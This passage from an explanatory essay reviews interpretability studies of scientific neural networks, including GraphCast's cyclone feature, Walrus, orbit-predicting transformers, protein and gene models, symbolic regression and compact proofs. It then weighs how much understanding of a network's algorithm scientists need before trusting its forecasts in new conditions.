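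In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations from layer 8, halfway through the network. The autoencoder they studied most closely had 4,096 features and could use only 32 of them to describe any one point.

To look for a feature that stood for tropical cyclones, they used maps from 2019 to 2021 on which people had marked where the storms were. For each feature, they fitted a small probe that had to decide from that feature alone whether a point was inside a cyclone. They scored each probe by

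F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the points it flagged that really were in a cyclone, and recall is the share of cyclone points that it flagged. A perfect probe scores 1. Only about one point in 10,000 was in a cyclone, so a probe that flagged every point would score about 0.0002. The best feature scored 0.48, whereas the best single unit scored 0.01. A score of 0.48 is still modest, since a detector would get it if about half its alarms were false and it also missed about half the cyclone points. But the feature was active in every major ocean basin that has cyclones, and it followed individual storms as they moved.

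The results for other kinds of weather were mixed. A single unit scored 0.30 for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, not far below the best features. No feature scored above 0.1 for blocking, in which a stationary pressure pattern holds up the weather around it. GraphCast may represent blocking across several features, or the autoencoder may have missed it.

Two more features rose and fell over the year with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts ice extent, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers it from the weather. They acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. A feature that responded to polar cold would probably correlate with ice extent too.

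MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights, the kind of control needed in light of the results of Sutter and colleagues. Its features had daily and seasonal rhythms too, because the weather data have them, so a rhythm alone is not evidence that training produced a feature. Most of the random network's strongest features marked regions of the globe, while those of the trained network looked more like weather, though the researchers made this comparison by eye.

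### Making a hurricane stronger

None of this shows that GraphCast uses the cyclone feature when it makes a forecast. To test that, MacMillan and Ouellette changed the feature while the network was forecasting Hurricane Ida, starting at noon on 28 August 2021, when the storm was rapidly strengthening. At every six-hour step for ten days, they replaced the feature's activation in layer 8 by

new activation = (1 + γ) · old activation

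with values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5. They left alone the part of the layer's activations that the autoencoder could not reproduce, so that the autoencoder's own errors would not affect the forecast.

The predicted storm grew stronger as γ increased. Its path stayed roughly the same and it still died out over land, although at γ = 0.5 it grew to an impossible strength. The other cyclones tested responded similarly. This is good evidence that the feature drives GraphCast's forecasts of storm strength, but it supports only a small part of a recovery claim.

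MacMillan and Ouellette also checked whether the altered storms obeyed known physics. In a real hurricane, the inward push of the pressure roughly balances the tendency of the circling air to fly outwards:

g · ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f·v

Here v is the speed of the wind around the eye, r the distance from its centre, Z the height of a surface of equal pressure, g the strength of gravity and f a number for the effect of the Earth's rotation. If the wind is 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre, at a latitude of about 20 degrees, the pressure surface must rise by about 5.4 metres for every kilometre outwards. If the wind increases to 60 metres per second, the slope must increase to about 7.6 metres per kilometre. For moderate values of γ, the wind and pressure in GraphCast's altered storms changed together as the equation requires. Conservation of mass and the vertical balance between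 pressure and gravity also held approximately.

This could mean that the feature represents a cyclone as a physical whole, with its wind and pressure linked. But the eight layers after the altered one were trained to produce realistic weather, and they might turn almost any moderate disturbance into a balanced storm, whatever the feature represents. MacMillan and Ouellette raise a similar possibility, that the network is repairing itself, and leave it for future research. Changing an unrelated feature by a comparable amount would help distinguish the two explanations.

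The balanced storms are weak evidence for the target claim. They show that GraphCast's output stays physically plausible when someone disturbs this feature. To judge whether GraphCast would forecast cyclones correctly over a warmer ocean, scientists would need to know what activates the feature and how later layers turn it into a wind speed, and nobody has yet traced either.

The autoencoder also found features that follow the mesh GraphCast uses to represent the globe and have nothing to do with weather. GraphCast's engineers made the mesh by repeatedly dividing a 20-sided solid into smaller triangles. Points from the early divisions have longer connections than the rest, and some features are active mainly at particular kinds of point, though the atmosphere has no such points. MacMillan and Ouellette don't know whether these features harm the forecasts. The features might be as harmless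 as artificial viscosity, but theory explained why that false assumption did no damage, and there is no comparable explanation for GraphCast's mesh.

A second study of GraphCast, *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Bevlich and Craig, 2026), made no interventions. It presents software for exploring a network's activations on a map. The user draws a circle around some weather, and the program uses principal component analysis to find the combination of the 512 numbers that varies most within the circle. It then maps that combination over the globe. Tempest and colleagues tried this on a smaller version of GraphCast, mainly on the last of the 16 layers and for a single six-hour forecast.

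When they circled a trough of low pressure over North America in March 2016, the combination was negative west of the trough and positive east of it. The same pattern appeared at other troughs across the northern hemisphere and moved with them the next day. It was much weaker in the southern hemisphere, and at a trough in June 2017 it tilted the other way. When they circled the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, the combination closely resembled a map of humidity. On a June day, high values of both reached Nigeria's northern border, but on a December day they reached only halfway up the country.

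The humidity result is less impressive than it looks, because GraphCast receives humidity as an input and the activations come from the last layer, just before the network converts them into a forecast. Two of the 512 numbers contributed strongly to both the trough and the humidity patterns. Tempest and colleagues say this may reflect a physical connection, or these units may simply respond to unrelated things. They offer the tool as a way to generate hypotheses, which is fair, because it found possible features but did not show that any of them drive forecasts.

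### Unstable features in Walrus

The same method gave much less clear results on Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion weights from the research organisation Polymathic AI. Walrus predicts how fluids and similar materials move, and trained on simulations of nineteen kinds of system, from astrophysics to acoustics. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, examined it on shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. Physicists know the equations for shear flow, and Walrus had trained on simulations of it, so the test involved no extrapolation.

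Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder on block 20 of the network's 40 blocks, which turned 2,816 activations into 22,528 features. To decide which ones to look at, they compared each feature's total activation over time with the flow's enstrophy,

E = ∫ |ω|² dA

where ω is how fast the fluid is spinning at each point and the integral adds up the whole area. Enstrophy is large when there are many strong vortices.

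The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy in the main simulation. That is far above 0.30, which correlations rarely exceeded when the enstrophy values were shuffled at random. But between 6 and 10 per cent of all the features (the paper gives both figures), well over a thousand, also exceeded 0.30. Shuffling may also have made this threshold too low, because two quantities that both change smoothly over time often correlate without being connected, and shuffling destroys the smoothness. Either way, a correlation with enstrophy is not enough to identify which feature represents it.

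The features' apparent meaning also changed. Early in two simulations with different viscosities, one feature marked matching bands of fluid in both, and other features matched just as well. Most of this agreement disappeared at later steps. A feature might follow one side of a boundary between layers at one step and show no recognisable pattern at the next. In a third simulation, even the features that best matched its enstrophy formed no clear patterns.

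Rosenfeld and Sonnewald suggest two reasons. Walrus may blur the flow, leaving less structure for its features to track, or it may spread its description of the flow over many weakly active features. Gradual blurring doesn't fit their experiment well, because Walrus predicted only the next state each time, always from six correct states from the numerical simulation, so errors could not build up.

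Over one step, Walrus's predictions looked the same as the numerical simulation, but Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found that the predicted flow had too little energy in medium-sized swirls and too much in small ones. In some other simulations, the predicted flow was too smooth. They compared these errors with changes in the features, but concluded that the relationship remains unclear.

They did not alter any features, so the study supports neither a recovery claim nor a target claim. It also doesn't show that Walrus has no physical structure inside, because they looked at only one layer and ranked its features by one physical quantity. In the networks that multiply numbers, an orderly algorithm looked like a jumble until someone analysed it in the right way, and the same could be true of Walrus. However, the study shows that a clear cyclone feature in GraphCast doesn't guarantee clear features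 in other scientific models.

### Good orbits and bad gravity

A network can also predict extremely well without any sign that it has learned the relevant physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems that followed Newton's laws. The transformer was trained to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

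Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network handled new tasks. In Newtonian mechanics, a system's future motion depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network had organised what it learned around that state, then after learning a new task from a few examples, it should give similar answers for systems in similar states. Vafa and colleagues call this test an inductive bias probe, where inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. They made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the state, briefly retrained the network on each, and compared its answers with those of a model that received the state directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

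In a more concrete version, they retrained the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Even for our own solar system, with 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, its predictions were poor. They then retrained it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions. They did this for five separate samples of systems, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas:

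| Sample | Formula for the force, apart from a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁·m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. Three of the formulas do not include distance. The program found Newton's law every time it summarised the model that had received the true state, so the search did not cause the errors.

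This test may have been unfair in one respect, because the orbits gave the network almost no information about the planets' masses. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. If Jupiter took the Earth's place, it would still go round the Sun in about a year, although the Sun would pull it about 318 times as hard. The simulated planets did not pull on each other either. Even a network that had learned gravity perfectly would therefore have had trouble predicting the force on an unfamiliar planet, whereas the model used for comparison was given the masses. This might explain errors in the size of the force, but it does not easily explain why the predicted force had nothing to do with distance.

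The test also doesn't show how the network predicts orbits. Vafa and colleagues chose not to examine its internal parts because, they said, these are hard to understand and may not indicate how a network behaves on new data. They also trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then retrained them to reconstruct the board. When a reconstructed board was wrong, its legal moves often still matched those on the real board. The networks had kept enough information to predict the next move, the task they were first trained on, and lost much of the rest. A network that predicts orbits may likewise keep only enough information to continue the curve.

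### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to this study in *From Kepler to Newton*. They got a transformer to represent gravitational force by changing how they trained it. They first looked for the cause of the earlier failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random list of numbers, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that, in the trained network, the best linear probe could recover a coordinate from these lists with an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Points on a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that cannot place a planet accurately will have trouble working out its distance from the Sun, and therefore the force on it.

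Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. When a network continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors grew quickly and sometimes sent the planet into the sun. Adding a little random noise to the past positions during training mostly fixed this, because the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs.

The networks still did not represent force precisely until Liu and colleagues limited how many past positions each network received. A network given 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. In a network given just two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, after Kepler, who found that orbits are ellipses, and the second Newtonian, after Newton,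 who explained why.

Newton's laws show why two positions are enough. If the time step Δt is short,

r_next ≈ 2·r_now − r_previous + a·Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity, which depends only on the current position in these simulations. For example, in the units that Liu and colleagues used, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 accelerates inwards at a rate of 1. If it is now at (1, 0), then after a step of 0.2 the formula puts its horizontal coordinate at 0.9799, and the exact value is 0.9801. A network that sees only two positions can hardly fit an ellipse, so it has to use something like this formula.

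Whether it really does so is less certain. Liu and colleagues tested the networks with linear probes, reported the best result from any layer, and did not change the encoded force to see whether the predicted orbit changed with it. They also acknowledge that a probe finds only what someone already thought to look for. Force was easy to check for because Newton had already discovered it, which makes this a case of what Wetzel and colleagues call verifying rather than discovering.

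Both algorithms suit the target system, the planets in the experiment, but the Keplerian networks predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, which disturbs a calculation based on two positions much more than one based on a hundred. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the less physical algorithm. They speculate that only a Newtonian network could predict situations unlike any in its training, but they did not test this. It is plausible, because an ellipse, like the epicycles described earlier, would fail for a comet that passed close to Jupiter.

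The design of the network also brought some theory into the experiment. Liu and colleagues describe the limit of two positions as a very simple assumption, that the future depends on the present and not on a long history. But they chose two because Newton's laws are second-order differential equations.

### Proteins and genes

Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids, the units that make up proteins, much as other language models train on words. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes studies that applied sparse autoencoders to one such model, ESM-2, and found features that match known parts of proteins. Some corresponded to binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, and others to structural motifs, shapes that occur in many proteins.

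Biologists established most of these categories by experiment before the networks existed, so they can check whether a feature is active in the right places. A match is some evidence that the network has learned something real about proteins, but it does not show how the network uses a binding-site feature, or whether its prediction for an unusual protein depends on one.

Results for models of single cells were worse. Geneformer and scGPT were trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Posner and colleagues report that a systematic study of the networks' attention found circuits that follow co-expression (the tendency of two genes to be active together) rather than the pathways by which genes control one another.

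The difference between co-expression and regulation matters when researchers alter genes. Suppose gene C switches on both A and B. A and B will then usually be active in the same cells, and a network can predict one from the other very well. But disabling A would not affect B, and a network that relies on co-expression would wrongly predict that it does. Consistent with this, Posner and colleagues cite a separate study in which models of this kind did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering genes. If the circuits follow co-expression, the recovery claim is true and the target claim is false for experiments on genes, although the same circuits could still be useful for recognising types of cell. A finding like this can lower trust in a model, which may be easier than raising it.

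### Replacing the network with an equation

If researchers could turn a network into a short equation, scientists could use the equation and put the network aside. The usual method is symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of variables, numbers and operations for a formula that fits well. Vafa and colleagues used it to get their laws of gravity. A simple version looks for the formula with the lowest value of

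error + λ · (number of symbols)

where λ sets how much accuracy the program will give up for the sake of brevity. Without a penalty of this kind, it could fit almost anything by making the formula longer.

Another method, SINDy, starts from a list of possible terms and keeps as few as it can. For a mass on a spring, with position x and velocity v, the list might give

dv/dt = c₁·x + c₂·v + c₃·x² + c₄·x·v + c₅·v²

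SINDy would then fit c₁ to c₅ to the data while keeping as many of them as possible at zero. If only c₁ and c₂ are nonzero, the result is the ordinary equation for a spring with friction. SINDy works directly on data, without a network.

A network can help find a formula by dividing the problem into parts. In a graph neural network, each planet can be a node, and one small subnetwork computes the effect of one body on another for every pair. The program then needs a formula only for one pair, not the whole solar system. Cranmer and colleagues extracted formulas from networks in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). Vafa and colleagues report that Lemos and colleagues later recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a graph neural network trained on orbits, after modifying its design. Liu and colleagues count both approaches among those that succeed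 because their designs have more structure than an ordinary transformer, such as symmetry or a division into interacting objects.

There is some reason to expect a short formula to extrapolate better than the network it came from. A long-standing idea in statistics, which Posner and colleagues mention, is that simpler models generalise better, because they have less freedom to fit accidents in the data. But many formulas can fit the same data, and some of the short ones are wrong. Between r = 1 and r = 1.5, for example, the formulas

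F = 1/r²

F = 1 − 1.77·(r − 1) + 1.32·(r − 1)²

never differ by more than about 0.01. At r = 3 the first gives 0.11 and the second about 2.7. A little noise in the data would make it impossible to choose between them on accuracy, and a count of symbols favours the first only because nature happens to use a simple power here. The formulas that Vafa and colleagues found are also short, yet none would be safe outside its own sample. Near r = 3.38, the one for Galaxy 1 swings up and down infinitely often.

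Those five formulas also show that a formula can describe a network reasonably well without describing the world. Vafa and colleagues fitted them to the network's outputs, so they summarise its predictions, whatever steps produced them. In the terms of Wetzel and colleagues, this is a functional interpretation, not a mechanistic one.

If scientists adopt the formula, they no longer need the recovery claim that the network really computed 1/r², because nobody will be running the network. They need only the target claim, and the network's track record does little to support it. Newton's law would be just as trustworthy if someone had found it by accident, because the evidence for it comes from centuries of observations and experiments, most of them on things the network never saw. An unfamiliar formula would need new tests to support it, as Balmer's did.

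Evidence for a formula does not automatically justify trusting the network it approximates, either. A weather service might find a formula that closely matches its network but keep using the network because it is slightly more accurate. The extra accuracy comes from whatever the formula leaves out, and evidence for the formula does not support that part.

Posner and colleagues say that most of symbolic regression's successes are rediscoveries of known equations for isolated physical systems. The method also needs the right variables. A program given masses and distances has a good chance of finding the law of gravity, but one given photographs of the night sky would first have to work out that mass and distance matter. Liu and colleagues say that extracting simple laws from large general-purpose networks, if they contain any, remains a challenge.

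### Whether explanation has to start in training

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf conclude from results like these that researchers look for explanations too late. Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting well, so it may never organise what it learns around the mechanisms that produce the data. If it doesn't, no method of interpretation could find those mechanisms afterwards. They also object that interpretability research studies "the *model*, not the *world*", which is close to the distinction between the recovery claim and the target claim.

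They propose a design called a Mechanistic World Model. It would have a library of mechanisms, each consisting of a rule and the kinds of variable that the rule applies to. Gravity would be one mechanism, with places for two masses and a distance. To explain a particular solar system, the model would apply that mechanism to each pair of bodies. A new solar system would need different masses and distances, but the same rule. Training would minimise

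complexity of the variables and mechanisms + penalty for failing to reuse mechanisms + prediction error

so that the model would have to explain many systems with a few simple parts. Posner and colleagues list ten existing systems that do some of this, and say that none does all of it. One of them, COMET, learns a library of rules for how objects affect each other and reuses them in new settings, but so far handles only pairs of objects.

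The experiments by Liu and colleagues support part of this view, since changes to training determined whether a network encoded force precisely. So does the comparison by Beucler and colleagues, described earlier, in which networks with conservation laws built in performed better in a warmer climate. In both cases, however, the network with the more physical structure was less accurate under the conditions it had trained on, and a weather service judged on next week's forecasts might not accept that loss of accuracy.

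The claim that such structure has to be encouraged is harder to defend. Ordinary training produced an exact algorithm in the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, and a cyclone feature in GraphCast that nobody had specified. Posner and colleagues rely heavily on the study by Vafa and colleagues, which they describe as showing that networks fail to internalise Newtonian mechanics. But that study tested how a network adapts to new tasks, and at least some of the network's failure seems to have come from the way the coordinates were divided up. Liu and colleagues got a better result without a library of mechanisms, using a plain transformer with numerical coordinates, some noise and a short memory.

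Posner and colleagues concede that nobody has built a complete Mechanistic World Model, and that it is an open question whether larger networks trained only to predict will develop explanatory structure on their own. Existing benchmarks mostly measure prediction, so they would not show whether such a model had worked. They argue that designing for explanation is the more direct route to explanatory structure, which is easier to accept than the claim that it is the only route. This approach may also be compatible with ordinary large networks. They cite work in which limiting attention connections gave simpler internal circuits in models of up to seven billion parameters.

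A model built this way would be easier to interpret, which would help with the recovery claim. It would still face the dilemma set out earlier, because simple and reusable mechanisms can be wrong. Epicycles were simple and reusable, since the same kind of circle, with a different size and speed, served for every planet. Newton's law is simpler and more reusable, but mainly because it also covers comets, tides and falling objects. Epicycles might therefore be a reasonable result for a model trained only on planetary data.

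## How much understanding trust requires

Nobody has yet recovered the whole algorithm of a working scientific network, so it matters how much of the algorithm scientists would need to understand. Proposals range from nothing to a mathematical proof, and a single example helps to compare them. Suppose a weather network trained on forty years of records forecasts hurricanes well. Planners in Jamaica want to know how much rain a storm like Melissa would bring if the sea were 3 degrees warmer. Scientists give the network a starting state from that warmer world, and it returns a figure. The planners can't wait to see whether the figure is right, because they have to decide now how large to build the drains.

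### Trust without looking inside

Computational reliabilists think scientists can trust a network without knowing anything about its internal parts. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek set out this view for simulations in 2018. Doboszewski and Elder quote a later version by Durán and Karin Jongsma, in which researchers may believe an AI system's results if its algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. Many biologists trust their microscopes for a similar reason, without knowing much optics.

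A good record can support a fairly precise claim. If a network has made n independent forecasts without a serious failure, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that

failure rate < 3/n (approximately)

because a network that failed more often would probably have failed at least once by now. After 300 forecasts, the rate is below about 1 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the next forecast comes from the same population as the first 300. A storm over a sea 3 degrees warmer does not, so the record gives no failure rate for it.

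Doboszewski and Elder defend a more careful version of reliabilism, using examples from astronomy. In one example, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Researchers trained a network on the volunteers' answers and ran it on the full archive, where it found 2,487 new trails. Nobody knew how the network recognised a trail, but this hardly mattered, because the scientists could check the images themselves. They confirmed 1,701 of the trails and left 786 unconfirmed, so much of the trust in the final list came from their own inspection.

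Doboszewski and Elder set three conditions for trusting an opaque method in familiar territory. The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities. Researchers must keep track of any bias their own choices introduce. They must also test the method in a domain they can already study by other means before they rely on it there. In new territory, the method's results must also agree with those of independent methods.

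Astronomers already use agreement in this way to make images of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio dishes, collects so little of the incoming signal that many different images fit its data. The team therefore reconstructs each image by several methods. For Sagittarius A*, most reconstructions showed a ring, but the positions of its bright spots depended on the method. The astronomers therefore trusted the ring and treated the spots as artefacts.

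The rain forecast fails the test of familiar territory because nobody has observed the warmer sea, and its training data also lack warm enough oceans. Researchers could add examples from simulations of a warmer world, as Rasp and colleagues did for clouds, but the network would then learn the simulations' mistakes. Doboszewski and Elder consider this a more pressing worry than the opacity of the networks. A network could learn to imitate simulations of the black hole Sagittarius A* perfectly and still be wrong about the black hole. The Event Horizon team compared its simulations with eleven observed properties, and none matched them all. Six experimental versions seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when the team ran them for longer.

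The remaining option is to compare the network with an independent method, such as a physics-based model of the same storm over the same warmer sea. If that model predicted a similar amount of rain, scientists would have a better reason to believe the network's figure, but most of the support would come from the physics, and the network would mainly have saved time. If the two disagreed, the network's record in today's climate wouldn't show which was right. Even agreement could mislead if the network had learned from ERA5, because those records come partly from a physical forecasting model, which might have the same errors as the model used as a check.

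Doboszewski and Elder discuss a case in which no independent check exists. PRIMO is a machine-learning method that sharpened the image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 by about a factor of two. It learned how fine detail usually correlates with coarse structure from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, and it uses these correlations to fill in detail finer than the telescope can resolve. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that nobody should treat claims based on the extra detail as reliable. PRIMO's developers seem to have been cautious too, since they also published a version blurred to the telescope's resolution. The hurricane network is in a similar position when it applies correlations from a cooler climate to a warmer one.

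So even on this defence of opaque methods, scientists should not rely on the rain forecast without an independent check. Doboszewski and Elder, however, would distrust a discovery that rested mainly on machine learning unless there were independent evidence for it or "an argument for its reliability". They don't say that such an argument could come from a network's internal parts, and they see little need for interpretable methods where their conditions hold. When those conditions fail, though, knowledge of the algorithm is one of the few remaining possible sources of such an argument.

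### Knowing how a network fails

Alvarado, who regards simulations as scientific instruments, replied to reliabilists that nobody can assess an instrument's reliability without knowing how it fails. A kitchen scale that has weighed everything correctly up to 2 kilograms may still be useless at 5, and nobody could tell this from its record. Someone who knows that the scale contains a spring, and that an overloaded spring stays stretched, will expect errors above some weight without testing it. Knowing in advance where a model should fail is one of the four contributions of theory described earlier.

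Reliabilists can answer that tests reveal failures too, but a test may show only that a method fails and not why. Doboszewski and Elder discuss a network that Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues developed using about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. It could infer the density of matter in a universe to about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. But a network trained on one family of simulations, IllustrisTNG, could not do this for galaxies from another, SIMBA, and one trained on SIMBA could not do it for galaxies from IllustrisTNG. The two families may differ in some way that matters, but because the network is opaque, researchers can't easily find out what it is. They therefore can't tell which family the real universe resembles in that respect, or whether the network would work on a real galaxy.

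Knowing how the rain-forecasting network fails could require understanding only a small part of it. Suppose researchers found that a few units estimate how much moisture the storm draws from the sea, and that their combined output stops rising at a sea temperature of 31 degrees because the training data contained hardly any warmer water. They would know that the network underestimates this moisture over a hotter sea, even if they understood nothing else about it. They could warn the planners that the rainfall forecast was probably too low, or retrain the network.

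This is enough to distrust the forecast, but not to trust it. There may be other faults, and researchers who found none might have looked in the wrong place. Engineers face the same problem with bridges, but they have a theory of how loads travel through steel, so they can work out where the weak points are likely to be. To do the same for a network, researchers would have to know its algorithm well enough to say which steps depend on the range of the training data.

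Luigi Scorzato took a stronger position in 2024, arguing that statistics alone cannot establish how reliable a model is, and that a plausible judgement of reliability requires the model to be interpretable. This seems too strong as a general rule. Forecasters had good reason to give weight to DeepMind's model during Melissa, although none of them could have described its algorithm, and astronomers had good reason to accept the asteroid trails. Scorzato's argument is more convincing for the warmer sea, because any estimate of the network's error there must assume something about how its behaviour changes as the water warms, and its past errors alone cannot justify that assumption.

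Much of this dispute depends on comparing networks with instruments. Reliabilists point out that people trust microscopes without understanding them, and Alvarado replies that someone has to know how a microscope fails. Eamon Duede argued in 2022 that belief in the reliability of deep learning reduces neither to trust in instruments nor to trust in experts. A microscope's makers can explain how it forms an image, even if its users can't, and a human forecaster can give reasons for a prediction and answer objections, but nobody can yet do either for a large weather network. If Duede is right, scientists have to work out what they need to know about a network for their intended use, not just ask which familiar source of knowledge it most resembles.

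### Understanding for a purpose

Beisbart describes opacity as the difficulty of knowing and understanding why results arise. He illustrates it with a climate simulation called HadCM3, which predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Someone could explain this figure in terms of the computer's electronics, its calculations, or the simulated climate. The first two explanations contain too much detail for anyone to follow in full. The climate explanation is manageable, because a scientist needs to know only the starting conditions, the model's equations, and that the program solves them accurately enough.

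Understanding the result takes more than knowing this explanation. Beisbart borrows from the philosopher Alison Hills the idea that someone who understands a result can also work out what would have happened if things had been slightly different. A scientist who understood the figure of 0.44 metres could say roughly how it would change with a different formula for clouds, and what would have to change for the sea to rise by only 0.32 metres. Both tasks are extremely difficult for a large climate simulation.

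Beisbart uses an imaginary super-scientist, Susan, to show that checking every step of a simulation would not be enough to understand its result. Susan knows the result of every calculation and has confirmed that each is correct. She may know that one variable was above 1 at a certain step, and that one step earlier it was above 0.8 and two other variables were each above 0.1, without realising that those earlier values were the reason. She also could not say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. Durán and Formanek had called a computation opaque if nobody can survey all the steps that justify its result. On that definition the simulation would not be opaque to Susan, but she might still have no idea why the sea rises.

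On this account, recovering a network's algorithm would give the network the readable level of explanation that a simulation already has. Researchers could then say that the network forecast more rain because one step estimated more evaporation and a later step turned it into heavier cloud.

One might object that scientists can find out what would happen in slightly different circumstances by running the model again. Beisbart considers this objection for simulations and replies that rerunning them takes too much computing time. On one type of processor, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours for each simulated month, so a run from 1990 to 2100 would take about 220 days. But learned weather models are usually much faster than the simulations they replace. Scientists could run the hurricane network thousands of times with slightly different sea temperatures and plot rainfall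 against temperature. By this measure, the network might seem less opaque than the simulation.

In this respect the network is easier to study, but the graph would only show what the network predicts. Its predictions for a warmer sea are in doubt, and producing a thousand instead of one doesn't make them more believable. Beisbart also notes that repeated runs mostly teach scientists how a model responds in rough, qualitative terms, and only to changes within the model. To decide whether the graph is right, scientists would need to know which steps produced it and compare those steps with what they know about storms.

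Beisbart treats opacity as a matter of degree, and calls a method opaque outright only if its opacity exceeds a standard that depends on the context. He doesn't say where that standard lies for any particular use, but his account suggests a way to set it, because the purpose determines which changes scientists need to reason about. For tomorrow's weather, they may not need to reason about any, since the record covers the conditions. The planners' question is about warmer water, so the scientists should understand how sea temperature affects the rainfall forecast. They could leave other parts of the algorithm unexamined, such as the steps that forecast fog in Norway, provided those steps don't affect the storm.

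Physicists can compare the network's algorithm with known physics. They can derive from thermodynamics that saturated air holds about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming, or about 22 per cent more for 3 degrees. If the network computed the moisture in the storm from a similar relation, they could defend that step over a warmer sea. If it relied on the time of year, as in the earlier example, the same step would barely respond to the extra heat, however well it had worked in the training climate. The standard therefore includes some support for the target claim. Beisbart's account does not, because it concerns only why a result arises within a model. Someone could understand why a network based on epicycles predicts what it does, even though planets do not move on epicycles.

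A standard tied to a purpose is more realistic than complete understanding, and it seems the best of those considered so far. Its one serious difficulty is that scientists can ignore the rest of the network only if they know it doesn't matter in the new conditions. The warmer climate might activate the idle units described earlier, which could change the forecast through a route nobody had examined. Scientists therefore need to establish an upper limit on the harm the unexamined parts could do.

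### From a mechanism to a proof

Mathematicians can sometimes prove a minimum accuracy for a learned model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using what they had learned about the networks. Each network received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to give the largest. The researchers trained 151 networks with different random starting weights, and on average these gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences.

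The simplest proof is brute force. There are 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a network on every one and count the correct answers. The result is exact and requires no understanding of the network. But each number added to the input creates 64 times as many sequences. Ten numbers would give more than a billion billion, and nobody could list every possible state of the atmosphere.

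To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks solve the task. The networks' attention gives larger numbers more weight. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number smaller by one. For the sequence 5, 9, 10, 3, the number 10 gets about 77 per cent of the weight, 9 gets about 22 per cent, and the other two get almost nothing. The network then copies whatever it attends to into its scores, so 10 scores highest.

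The first shortcut uses only the general structure of this mechanism. Because attention takes a weighted average, the scores for a complicated sequence are limited by the scores for simpler ones. Gross and colleagues proved that a network must be right about a sequence if it is right about certain simpler sequences with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number. To cover 20, 5, 9, 3, for example, the computer checks sequences such as 20, 5, 5, 3 and 20, 9, 9, 3. The work is now roughly proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴, and they call this the cubic proof. It counts a sequence as wrong unless it can show that the network gets it right, so the guaranteed accuracy is slightly below the true accuracy.

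Even shorter proofs rely on details of how the network works. In the part of the weights that determines attention, one pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. A proof can use that pattern alone and calculate a limit on the effect of everything else. To avoid checking every combination of three numbers, it can also group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume that the network handles each of them as badly as it handles the worst one.

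| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter than cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one improvement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees shrink because a proof has to cover the worst case. An ordinary ablation replaces a part of the network with zero or an average, but a proof has to allow for every part researchers can't account for taking whatever value would do the most harm. The improvement in the last two rows of the table makes this worst case less extreme. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on the same number. When the number is 1, they contribute +5 and −5, and when it is 2, they contribute −5 and +5, so the total is always 0. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives −5 twice, which suggests that the total might be −10.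 Gross and colleagues avoided much of this error by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other, so that the proof did not treat the number as 1 and 2 at once.

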